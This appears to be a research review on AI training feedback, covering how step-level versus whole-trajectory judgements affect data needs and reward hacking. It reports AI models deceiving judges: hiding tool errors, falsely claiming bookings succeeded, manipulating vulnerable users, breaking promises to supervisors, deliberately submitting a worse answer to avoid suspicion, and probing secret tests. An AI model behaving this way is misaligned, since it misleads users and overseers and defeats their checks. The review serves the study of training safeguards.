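Later experiments have tested similar ideas on language models, with important changes to the method. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right loan decision after reading it. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent can't coordinate with its own later self. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

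This isn't a failure of the 2020 algorithm, because each score in the loan experiment depended on the results of the summary it rewarded. In decoupled approval, the person judges an action that has had no results.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler kind of separation. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded its answer, but an outside measure of quality set the reward regardless of the grade.

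When the models' grades of their own work were the reward, the grades for summaries exceeded the summaries' measured quality by about 0.92 on average. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. Summary quality was about 0.20 for a version that never graded itself. When the reward ignored the grade, the gap for summaries fell to about 0.55. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining gap to overconfidence that the models had anyway. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap disappeared or became negative.

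The result supports the principle that a model shouldn't control the score it learns from. It is weaker support for decoupled approval, because Africa and Ting replaced the corrupted score with a reliable one, while decoupled approval has to learn from scores that can still be corrupted. A self-grade also raises only the score of the answer it accompanies, which makes it a self-aggrandising action. Drawing a second answer for the model to grade would not have removed the incentive to grade generously.

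## How much more data whole-trajectory feedback needs

MONA and decoupled approval both need a judgement for every step. That extra work is easier to justify if agents learn much more slowly from judgements of whole trajectories. Theorists have calculated the slowdown, which depends heavily on whether people give a total score, a yes-or-no judgement, or a comparison between trajectories.

### Ten unknown values

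Suppose the email assistant can take ten kinds of action, each with a fixed value to the user that the program has to learn. In one trajectory, the assistant takes each action once. If the user reports the exact value of every step, the program learns all ten values from this trajectory.

If she gives only the total, the program has one equation with ten unknowns:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀ = T

Repeating the trajectory would produce the same equation. The program needs at least ten linearly independent totals, meaning that none can be calculated from the others. The assistant can get them by running nine more trajectories, each replacing a different one of actions 2 to 10 with a second use of action 1. If replacing action 4 raises the total from 50 to 53, action 1 is worth 3 more than action 4. The nine differences and the original total determine all ten values.

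Step labels therefore need a tenth as many trajectories, but the user gives ten judgements either way.

Noise makes the totals less useful. Suppose the value of each step varies randomly and independently around its average with a variance of 1, so a total of ten steps has a variance of 10. With step labels from one trajectory, the estimated difference between actions 1 and 4 has a variance of 2. With two totals, it has a variance of 20. To match the precision of the step labels, the assistant would have to run all ten trajectories ten times, and the user would have to give 100 totals.

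However, the agent only needs to know which plan has the highest total, not an accurate value for every action. For the original trajectory, the estimated total has a variance of 10 whether the user scores ten steps and the program adds them up or she gives the total herself. Coarse feedback can therefore require less extra data than the individual values suggest.

### Learning from totals

Theorists often measure learning speed by regret, the reward that an agent misses while it learns. Over K episodes, this is

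regret(K) = Σ (expected return of the best policy − expected return of the policy used in episode k)

If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, extended the idea of solving for step values to tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. They assume that each total is the sum of random step rewards between 0 and 1, and that the program can see every state and action. It chooses the rewards r that minimise

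Σ (dₖ · r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖²

Here dₖ counts how often the agent took each action in each state during episode k, Vₖ is the total for that episode, and λ sets a penalty on extreme estimates.

If the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions, its regret is at most about SAH√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it also has to learn how the environment responds, the practical algorithm from Efroni and colleagues has a regret bound of S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, provided that SA is at least H. With a reward for every step, the best possible bound is about H√(SAK). The gap is large, but it grows only as a power of the episode length, and part of it comes from a shortcut that makes the algorithm fast enough to run. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could narrow the gap.

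They also warn that a policy-gradient algorithm trained directly on the totals can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find.

### One yes or no per episode

A yes-or-no label contains less information than a total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that a person calls a trajectory good with probability

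σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the trajectory's score, a weighted sum of d known features. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score doesn't have to split into step rewards. Over N episodes, the main part of the regret is at most about

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N

B limits the size of the weights, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ over the possible scores. The bound grows only as a power of H if B and κ stay fixed, but κ can grow as fast as e^B.

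The slope matters because a person who almost always says yes reveals very little. Raising a score from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of a yes from 50 to 62 per cent, which a few hundred labels would show. Raising it from 8 to 8.5 lowers the chance of a no from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,900. So if longer trajectories have larger scores, their labels are less informative.

The algorithm behind this bound may also take too long to run. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for features that add up over steps and that the agent can explore thoroughly. Its regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times for the original algorithm.

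### Comparing trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies agents that run two trajectories per round and learn only which one a person prefers. It again uses the Bradley–Terry formula with scores based on d features. If the agent knows how the environment responds, regret over T rounds grows roughly as d√T, multiplied by factors that depend on the slope of σ and the size of the features. When features add up over steps, their size can grow in proportion to H. If the agent has to learn how the environment responds, the regret bound gains terms of about H²√(SAdT) and H^(3/2)S√(AdT).

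These results don't separate the agent's work from the person's, but *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) counts episodes and comparisons separately. Its algorithm keeps a set of reward functions that fit the person's comparisons so far. If these functions roughly agree on the reward for a new trajectory, the algorithm uses that reward without asking the person. Otherwise, it has the person compare the trajectory repeatedly with one fixed trajectory, then discards the functions that don't fit the answers.

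With this method, the agent needs no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards, and the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes. When people compare single steps in a small task, getting within ε of the best return takes about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. Here α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward.

The factor 1/α² can make whole-trajectory comparisons require far more data. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards of two steps differ by at most 1, which makes 1/α² about 26. The total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, which makes 1/α² about 485 million. This worst case comes from the range of the totals rather than the number of steps. Comparing trajectories of similar quality would keep the differences small, but this method compares every trajectory with a fixed one from a random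 policy.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the program knows how the chance of each choice depends on the difference in reward. The person's choices must be somewhat inconsistent for the program to learn how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose she always picks the better trajectory, and her choices show that outcome X is better than an outcome worth 5, which is better than one worth 0. The program still can't determine whether X is worth 8 or 12, so it can't work out whether getting 5 for certain is better than an even chance of 0 or X. Asking her the same question repeatedly would help only if her answers varied independently, and a real person would probably repeat herself.

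### How many segments to judge

Giving feedback on segments of an episode is a compromise between feedback on every step and feedback on the whole trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and gives the agent either the total reward or a yes-or-no signal for each one.

When feedback gives the total reward for each segment, using more segments hardly reduces regret. If the agent knows how the environment responds, regret is at most about SA√(HK), and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(SAHK). The number of segments affects the upper bound only logarithmically. As in the example with ten actions, shorter segments provide more numbers, but each covers less of the total that the agent needs to predict.

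With yes-or-no labels, more segments can help enormously, because a shorter segment has a smaller total and σ is steeper there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to large tasks in which d known features determine the rewards and the environment's responses. They prove that, after enough episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about

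exp(H × r_max / 2m) × d × √(Km)

where r_max is the largest possible step reward. For a fixed average loss, this makes the minimum number of episodes proportional to m × exp(H × r_max / m). Each episode needs m judgements, so the minimum number of judgements is m times larger. The table applies these formulas to episodes of 100 steps with r_max = 0.5, and sets the lowest value in each of the last two columns to 1.

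| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Episodes needed | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 20 | 810 | 119 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. Dividing further stops saving episodes at around 50 segments and stops saving judgements at around 25. In general, these turning points are at m = H × r_max for episodes and half that for judgements. They are only rough guides, because the formula is a worst-case lower limit and leaves out constants.

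Du and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100-step episodes. With yes-or-no labels, regret rose very sharply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1, but with totals it barely changed. A program generated all the labels from a fixed reward function.

Equal segments gave the best bound even when Liu and colleagues let their algorithm choose the cuts after seeing each trajectory, so cutting episodes at natural boundaries instead would not improve it. The bound grows exponentially with segment length, so lengthening one segment adds more than shortening another removes. With r_max = 0.5, dividing 20 steps into two segments of 10 gives about 2 × e⁵ ≈ 297, while segments of 15 and 5 steps give e^7.5 + e^2.5 ≈ 1,820. This calculation assumes that people judge a clip equally well wherever it starts and ends.

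### Why outcomes may be almost as informative as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome supervision is not much harder than process supervision if the data cover enough behaviour. They study an agent that learns from stored trajectories and measure coverage by

C = the largest value of (how often the new policy takes an action in a state) / (how often the data contain it)

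Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, the state records only the step number, and the data come from choosing actions at random. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as the data do at every step, so C = 2. But only 1 in 1,024 random trajectories matches the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. Earlier analyses of learning from outcomes often depended on this trajectory ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

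Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough. Their program fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, much as Efroni and colleagues do. If trajectory totals lie between 0 and 1, its error in predicting a new policy's return is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. An error of ε therefore takes about H³C × log(|R| / δ) / ε² trajectories. Even with step rewards, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least about C/ε² in the worst case.

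The proof is difficult because errors can cancel: a reward model can overvalue one step, undervalue another and still get the total right. Suppose the email assistant writes either a formal or a friendly first email, then proposes either one date or three. If the model overvalues both styles by 1 and undervalues both proposals by 1, every total is correct, so the mistakes can't lead the agent to a worse plan. If the model overvalues only the formal style and undervalues only the single date, the total is correct for a formal email with one date, but too high for a formal email with three dates and too low for a friendly email with one date. Data that include these combinations will expose the mistake.

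The argument depends on the Markov property. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so data that visit a state often will combine different beginnings with different endings. If the predicted totals are nearly always right, the total error before that state must be nearly constant, and so must the total error after it. States where these errors vary must be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most C times as often as the data do. Adding up this risk over the steps gives a bound that grows as a power of H rather than exponentially.

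A similar result holds for comparisons of whole trajectories, but the error bound is multiplied by V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The number of comparisons needed can therefore still grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Jia and colleagues regard this growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

They also examine how to turn outcomes into step scores when a program can continue from any step and check the result. Training still favours the best policy if each step is scored by its advantage, which is how much the step changes a reference policy's chance of success. Scoring each step by the chance of success after it can favour a worse policy. Suppose plan A succeeds only if the assistant takes one particular action out of ten at the next step, and plan B succeeds 60 per cent of the time whatever it does next. A reference policy that acts at random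 has a 10 per cent chance of success after choosing A. The chances add up to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the best version of A and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for B, so training would favour B, the worse plan. If the reference policy also chooses between the plans at random, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time overall. The advantages then add up to (0.1 − 0.35) + (1 − 0.1) = 0.65 for A and (0.6 − 0.35) + (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.25 for B, so training would favour A.

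### Where the argument may fail in practice

For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the task with ten choices, recording the whole history in the state raises C from 2 to 1,024, and with 30 choices C would be about a billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states then reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. Outcome and process supervision still have similar guarantees, but both may require an impractical amount of data. The result is more useful in fields such as robotics, where an agent can reach the same position in many ways.

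The factor of H³ can also be large, reaching 216 million for the five-hour task with 600 steps. It comes from an upper bound, so the amount of data actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large practical advantage for step labels. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage in experiments, such as the one Lightman and colleagues found on hard maths problems, probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. A designer who has to use those algorithms would still benefit from step labels.

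Step labels can also contain information that outcome labels lack. In the theorem, both kinds of supervision measure the same reward, either at each step or as a total. But people who label reasoning usually mark whether each step is valid, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that outcome labels reveal this only if valid and invalid steps lead to different results. If every garden pond had 2-metre sides, outcome labels could not reveal that the model adds the sides instead of multiplying them, because both give 4.

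### Human error and influence

These models use a fixed rule for the size of a person's error. Du and colleagues assume that every step adds its own random error to a total, so a longer segment has a noisier total. Real judges may behave differently. If the email assistant's user has an error variance of 1 in every judgement, however many steps it covers, one judgement of ten steps has an error variance of 1, while the sum of ten step scores has an error variance of 10. The single judgement is then more accurate and takes less work. But if she forgets half of what happened and her error variance for the whole trajectory is 50, the step scores are more accurate. Choosing between the two kinds of feedback therefore requires measurements of real people's errors.

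Asking users for feedback more often may also change their answers. Efroni and colleagues suggest that users may lose patience and judge a product more harshly, but their theorems don't include this effect.

The models also assume that the agent can't influence the user who judges it. If flattery adds 5 to the total she gives an episode, least squares will correctly estimate that effect, and more data will only make the estimate more precise. Because the theorems treat her labels as measurements of the true reward, an agent that flattered her in every episode could have a measured regret of zero.

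## Whether seeing the whole trajectory exposes tampering or rewards it

A judge who waits for the complete trajectory has more evidence. If the email assistant hides a supplier's complaint on Monday, its user may find out on Wednesday, when the supplier calls to ask why she never answered. But by Wednesday the assistant has also had three days to influence her. If she is still pleased when she rates the trajectory, training reinforces every step in it, including hiding the complaint.

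### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published an argument against myopic training, and Rohin Shah answered it in the comments. Ngo said that myopic training makes the supervisor's job much harder. When an agent sends an email, the supervisor has to decide immediately whether it was good. In ordinary training, she can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then, because the algorithm passes credit back to the email.

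To get around this, Shah suggested that the designer record the whole trajectory and the supervisor read it before scoring each action separately. Training would still count only each action's own score. He added that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use any rewards until the attempt is over, so they could run unchanged.

Ngo replied that this rewards manipulation again. If n actions together convince the supervisor that the result is wonderful, and she reads all of them before scoring any, she will score all n more highly. Suppose the email assistant arranges an inconvenient visit in three steps. It looks up which phrases its user likes, asks the supplier to send her a compliment, and writes her a glowing report. If she had scored each step before seeing the next, she might have given them 1, 1 and 3. After reading everything, she thinks the visit is a triumph and gives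 each step 4. She would have given three steps of honest work 3 each. Because she has already assigned credit for the outcome to each step, which the algorithm would otherwise have to do, training with γ = 0 favours the manipulation at every step, just as ordinary training would if she gave the manipulation 12 at the end and honest work 9.

Shah agreed that a designer who worries about manipulation over n actions should have someone judge the trajectory before it reaches n actions. But he thought rewards go wrong in many other ways. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles. A person who saw the boat circling would not approve, however late she saw it. Shah accepted that a person handing out rewards could also have stopped the boat, so he argued instead that people are better at giving approval than rewards.

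Ngo conceded that he had confused scoring an action after seeing its consequences with letting the algorithm credit the action with later rewards. He corrected his post and named Shah's arrangement "semi-myopia". He thought it would remove some of the disadvantage of myopic training but be more open to manipulation.

Ngo and Shah did not settle whether judging an agent's actions earlier prevents manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate enough prediction contains the propaganda, which may sway her. If her predictions are too vague for that, he argued, they are also too vague for her to reward an agent for making the right bolt for a rocket months before anyone needs it. Shah answered that people often judge actions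 by habit and rules of thumb, without working out the consequences. He also expected the supervisor to have help from AI systems, which could make her more capable than the agent.

Ngo's objection is compatible with the case for freezing the reward model during an episode. Freezing prevents feedback from changing the reward model mid-episode, but it doesn't protect the final judgement. In Ngo's scenario, the supervisor scores the same trajectory in which she was manipulated.

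### Rating advice after its consequences

The best evidence that later judgement can help concerns chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. A user who rates such a chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how her choice will turn out, and the chatbot's own words shape her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two ways of valuing the advice:

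foresight value = Σ (probability the user gives each outcome) × (value of the outcome)

hindsight value = Σ (probability a simulator gives each outcome) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A suitable television at the best price is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and she is 90 per cent sure it is right, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on her rating therefore favours the lie over an honest answer that leads her to buy nothing. An accurate simulator shows that the television lacks 8K, so the hindsight value of buying is −1 and training favours the honest answer.

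Liang and colleagues used a simulator because letting real people make bad purchases to train a chatbot would be costly and ethically doubtful. They kept the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot's claims could not bias the simulated outcome in its favor. The simulator may still be wrong, and a chatbot could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

In each scenario, the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features, and the user had to ask about them. The large language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the users and the simulator. For each kind of advice, it produced 11,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and validate smaller models. Satisfaction rose during training whether Llama judged the conversations before or after seeing the outcome, but the true value of the users' choices rose only when it judged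 them afterwards, and fell below zero when it judged them before.

The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots with 200 people. Participants chose a product or bought nothing, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True value of the choice | Regret |
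|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the simulated outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that hindsight can remove a reward for lying, although both the judges and the outcomes in training were simulated, and each outcome depended on a few facts about a product. Both kinds of feedback came after the conversation ended, so waiting for the end of a trajectory isn't enough if the consequences that matter come later.

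### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about hindsight. In their loan task, reward hacking returned when each summary's approval depended on the decision of a frozen copy of the model, even though training was still myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation addresses a single-step hack, telling users what they want to hear, but not multi-step hacks. They prefer to judge actions by foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the judge AI assistance.

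The two results are consistent given what produced each outcome. The shopping chatbot's words could not change a television's resolution, so seeing the outcome corrected the user's false belief that it was 8K. In the loan task, the outcome came from a second reader whom the summary could influence. The data also rewarded the forbidden use of nationality, so hindsight accurately reflected a flawed score.

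Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The later ones depend more on outcomes and should also earn more of the measured reward.

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Outcomes she relies on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | None | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
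| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | None | The action may look more useful than it is |
| A better predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | None | The forecast may include the gains from a hack that nobody mentions |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | Her own | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
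| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent's, simulated | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and she works back from its rewards | The agent's, real | The same hacks pay as in ordinary training |

The loan test is an example of an agent nudging whoever finishes the task, which here is the frozen copy instead of the overseer. Nobody has yet compared all six on a realistic task, so the order is based mainly on reasoning about incentives.

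Shah's 2020 suggestion ranks near the bottom of the table if the supervisor simply approves whatever led to a good result. It is safer if she refuses to approve steps she recognises as bad, regardless of the result. Shah is the senior author of the MONA paper, which excludes approval based on the observed consequences of an action. On this point he has moved towards Ngo's position, though he still favours myopic training, which Ngo did not favour in his post.

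### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the discussion so far, the supervisor could read everything the agent did, but often she can't. A chatbot may consult web pages that its user never sees, and a software agent may produce thousands of lines of records. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what training rewards in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their judge compares trajectories after they are complete, but she sees only some of what happened and has to guess the rest.

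Let G be the true return of a trajectory and G_obs the return that the judge infers from what she sees. Her error is one of two kinds:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

It follows that G_obs = G + overestimation − underestimation. Training on her comparisons finds a policy with the highest average G_obs. If this policy has a lower average true return than the best policy, it must make her overestimate more or underestimate less, because it looks at least as good to her. Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy shows at least one of two faults, provided that the same events always look the same to her. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because she overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true return to reduce her underestimation.

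In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying a broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working. Filan pointed out that overjustification has the advantage of keeping anyone who is checking up on an agent informed.

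In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 to her, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. If she sees no error and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the computer is untouched, she values the outcome at 0.4 × −5 = −2. After a failed installation, hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's score from −4 to −2 while making the real result worse. Hiding the error lowers the score only if she puts that chance below 20 per cent.

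A program can sometimes correct for this if it knows exactly what the judge sees and what she believes about the rest. Her comparisons may then determine the true return, apart from a constant that doesn't matter. But different returns may also fit the same comparisons, and choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

### Training on ratings of finished work

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* shows how hidden actions can distort ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the tool and tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the error, or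 to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked for advice about something harmful they were considering, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. These users had seen a consequence of the advice before they rated the model, but only an early, pleasant one. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, though real harms often appear long after the benefits.

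They also tested what happens when few users reward bad behaviour. In simulated conversations resembling therapy, some users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rated it highly for encouraging harmful impulses. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful impulses while treating other users properly. Someone reading a random sample of complete conversations would mostly have found good advice.

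Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the manipulation, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers had designed some users to reward manipulation, so the experiments show that a model will learn to find such users through training, but they don't measure how common those users are.

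Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people judging a model's finished work. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In another, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. Each group judged a model before and after reinforcement learning. For the question-answering models, the researchers learned the reward from human judgements. They didn't have enough of this data for the programming model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose easy tests because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple ones.

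Training made people approve the models' work more often but hardly improved the work. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented evidence or chose it selectively, and their programs were harder to read.

Later work casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the original study's code. In one setting, the program cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to identify the right answer, so a model could learn to be persuasive but not to be right. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one setting, with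 the bugs fixed and a newer model. Training then greatly improved the answers, and they found no sign that it taught the model to mislead. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had co-led the study of simulated users.

The original study therefore provides little evidence about how often standard training misleads judges. It does suggest that this might happen when an agent can't do the task, because improving its presentation may be the only way left to raise its score.

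### Reward-seeking in newer models

The models in those studies are old and were trained on much shorter tasks than current agents face. Research on newer models covers a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be a person, but is more often a program or another model.

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed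 these preferences. The bigger the difference in how the copies then behaved, the more the model's behaviour depended on the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

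| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion about doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did with this belief, so most of the change came from teaching it that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

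The same method worked on harmless matters such as the choice between single and double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. Its choices between those other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on average across 14 coding tests, but weak or mixed on some. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests raised its average shift towards the grader on one such choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5's shift rose much less, from 2 to 15 points.

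Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. They didn't compare it with approving steps in advance, so their results don't show that judging later makes models more reward-seeking. The o3 versions also differ from the released model, which had safety training. The experiment does establish that a model can learn to behave according to what it expects a judge to reward. Such a model may behave well throughout a trajectory because it expects someone to read it.

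Højmark and colleagues also review reports on models from 2026. According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The worse solution would have given a judge who saw nothing else less reason for suspicion, but a record of the unauthorised access would have exposed what the model did.

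Written reasoning doesn't always show when a model is thinking about a grader. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward.

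Other models act directly on the grading process. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model's detected cheating rate on METR's standard set-up for agents was the highest of any public model so far. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely behave in such ways, including by writing the expected test answers into their programs, training on test data and playing down problems.

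### When waiting exposes tampering and when it rewards it

Whether a longer view helps depends on two quantities that usually rise together. Suppose a manipulation adds g points to the agent's score if the judge misses it, and she takes off c points if she catches it, which happens with probability q. On average the manipulation is worth

(1 − q) × g − q × c

so training discourages it only if q is greater than g / (g + c).

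Suppose the email assistant's user takes off 6 points for any manipulation she catches. If she judges a single email, she might catch a manipulation 10 per cent of the time, and one she misses might gain the assistant only 1 undeserved point. The manipulation is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 points on average. If she judges the whole trajectory, she might catch it 30 per cent of the time, but the assistant has had longer to influence her and she credits every step, so a manipulation she misses gains 4 points. It is now worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point. Training therefore encourages the manipulation more strongly, even though she catches it three times as often. If she also had the mail server's log and caught half of all attempts, the manipulation would be worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point.

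Waiting is therefore most likely to expose tampering when the agent can't alter the evidence that arrives later. Whether a television has 8K resolution is evidence of this kind, and so is a log the agent can't edit. The judge also needs time to read the evidence and must be willing to mark down a step that led to a result she likes. An agent that has learned to anticipate checks lowers q, as the model that spoiled its own perfect score tried to do.

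Waiting to give feedback is more likely to reward tampering when the later evidence reaches the evaluator through the agent, such as in its own summary, or through someone else the agent can influence. The same is true if she can't see some of the agent's actions, or if the benefits arrive before she judges and the harm arrives after. If an assistant conceals that a supplier has cancelled Tuesday's visit, it gains if she marks it on Monday evening and loses if she marks it on Tuesday, when nobody comes. But if it then persuades her that the supplier forgot, even Tuesday's marks may reward it.
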